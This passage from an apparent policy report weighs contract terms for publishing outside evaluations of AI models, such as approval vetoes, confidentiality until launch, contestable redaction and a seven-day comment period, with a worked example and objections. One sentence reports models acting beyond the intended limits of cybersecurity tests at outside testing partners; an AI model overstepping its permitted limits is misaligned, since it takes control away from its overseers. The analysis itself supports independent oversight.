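Giving the developer more time would do little to fix the main weakness of such scores. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that test results may reveal little about how a model behaves in other settings. NIST gave a similar warning when it launched a programme to test models on data that developers haven't seen. Because the programme began with few tests, its early scores may not predict performance in all real uses, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. A buyer would learn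 more from a clear description of the test and a quick retest when the developer changes the model.

### The main terms in use

The table applies the timetables to four common terms.

| Term | Effect on the four reports | Most useful change | Basis for the judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval without a deadline | Any of them can miss its date if the developer doesn't answer | Treat silence as consent after seven days | Evidence from medicine that a veto can delay a finding for years. Whether the risk outweighs a possible loss of access is partly a value judgement |
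| Confidentiality until launch | Too late for the release decision, harmless for the benchmark score, and potentially endless for findings about internal models | Add a date after which evaluators may publish even without a launch | The arithmetic of dates. How much influence outsiders should have over a launch is a value judgement |
| Redaction that evaluators can contest publicly | All can appear on time if redaction has a deadline | Set that deadline, and make each redaction expire | Evidence that METR could publish its conclusions despite heavy redaction. How far readers should trust conclusions they can't check is a value judgement |
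| Fixed comment period of seven days | All can appear on time | Add a narrow right to redact | Evidence that four developers accepted a week's review. They might not accept it for their most sensitive work |

A seven-day comment period with a narrow redaction right is the best default. It gives the developer a chance to correct errors and protect secrets, and the report still comes out if the developer does nothing. Reuters reported that Anthropic's agreement with METR lets the evaluator question redactions publicly. The agreement would come close to this standard if it also had a public deadline.

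A developer's right to approve publication can be acceptable in private consulting, but if the developer cites the work as outside assurance, it should at least say that it could have blocked the report.

People who agree on all the facts can still disagree about these terms. In the earlier worked example, the 45-day approval process reduced the report's value by 46%. Someone who thinks outsiders have no claim to influence the launch would not count the 10 units that came from informing that decision. The delay would then reduce the value by only 24%, from 25 units to 19, and better access might make up for the loss more easily.

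### Objections to fixed dates

A deadline may lead evaluators to publish weak work. A comment period doesn't create that pressure by itself, because it starts when the evaluators deliver a draft, and they can wait until they think the draft is ready. The pressure comes from the date of the decision, which an embargo doesn't change. In the worked example, two more weeks of checking would have moved publication from 20 June to 4 July, too late for the release decision. To make up for the 10 units lost, the checking would have had to raise the report's chance of improving the hospital's purchase from 25% to about 40%, and its chance of improving the vote from 15% to about 24%. A draft that checking could improve that much is probably too weak to publish as a finished report, but the evaluators could publish its best-supported results and label them preliminary.

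Developers can also point to evaluators' own security problems. METR disclosed two incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, attackers probed METR's public systems. METR believes no sensitive information was reached. In August, OpenAI (2026) reported that models had acted beyond the intended limits of cybersecurity tests at two outside testing partners.

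These incidents are good reasons to demand strong security before sharing a model. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes suitable measures, including security tests and audits at least once a year, and automatic escalation of alerts left unresolved for 12 hours. But none of the incidents happened because an evaluator published a report, so they do little to justify a veto over publication. Evaluators may still misjudge which detail would help an attacker. When they and the developer disagree, a government testing institute could decide within a few days, and the report could omit the disputed detail until then.

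The strongest objection is that a private report may already have led the developer to fix the problem. OpenAI changed its tests of gpt-oss after outside reviewers privately recommended improvements, months before METR published its summary. A few weeks' delay does the public little harm if the developer has repaired the fault, an independent retest has confirmed the repair, and nobody outside the developer faces a decision that depends on it. Evaluators should still publish eventually, because a record of past faults helps people judge the developer's next assurances. The GPT-5.5 case did not meet the last two conditions, because no independent tester had confirmed the repair and customers were about to start using the model.
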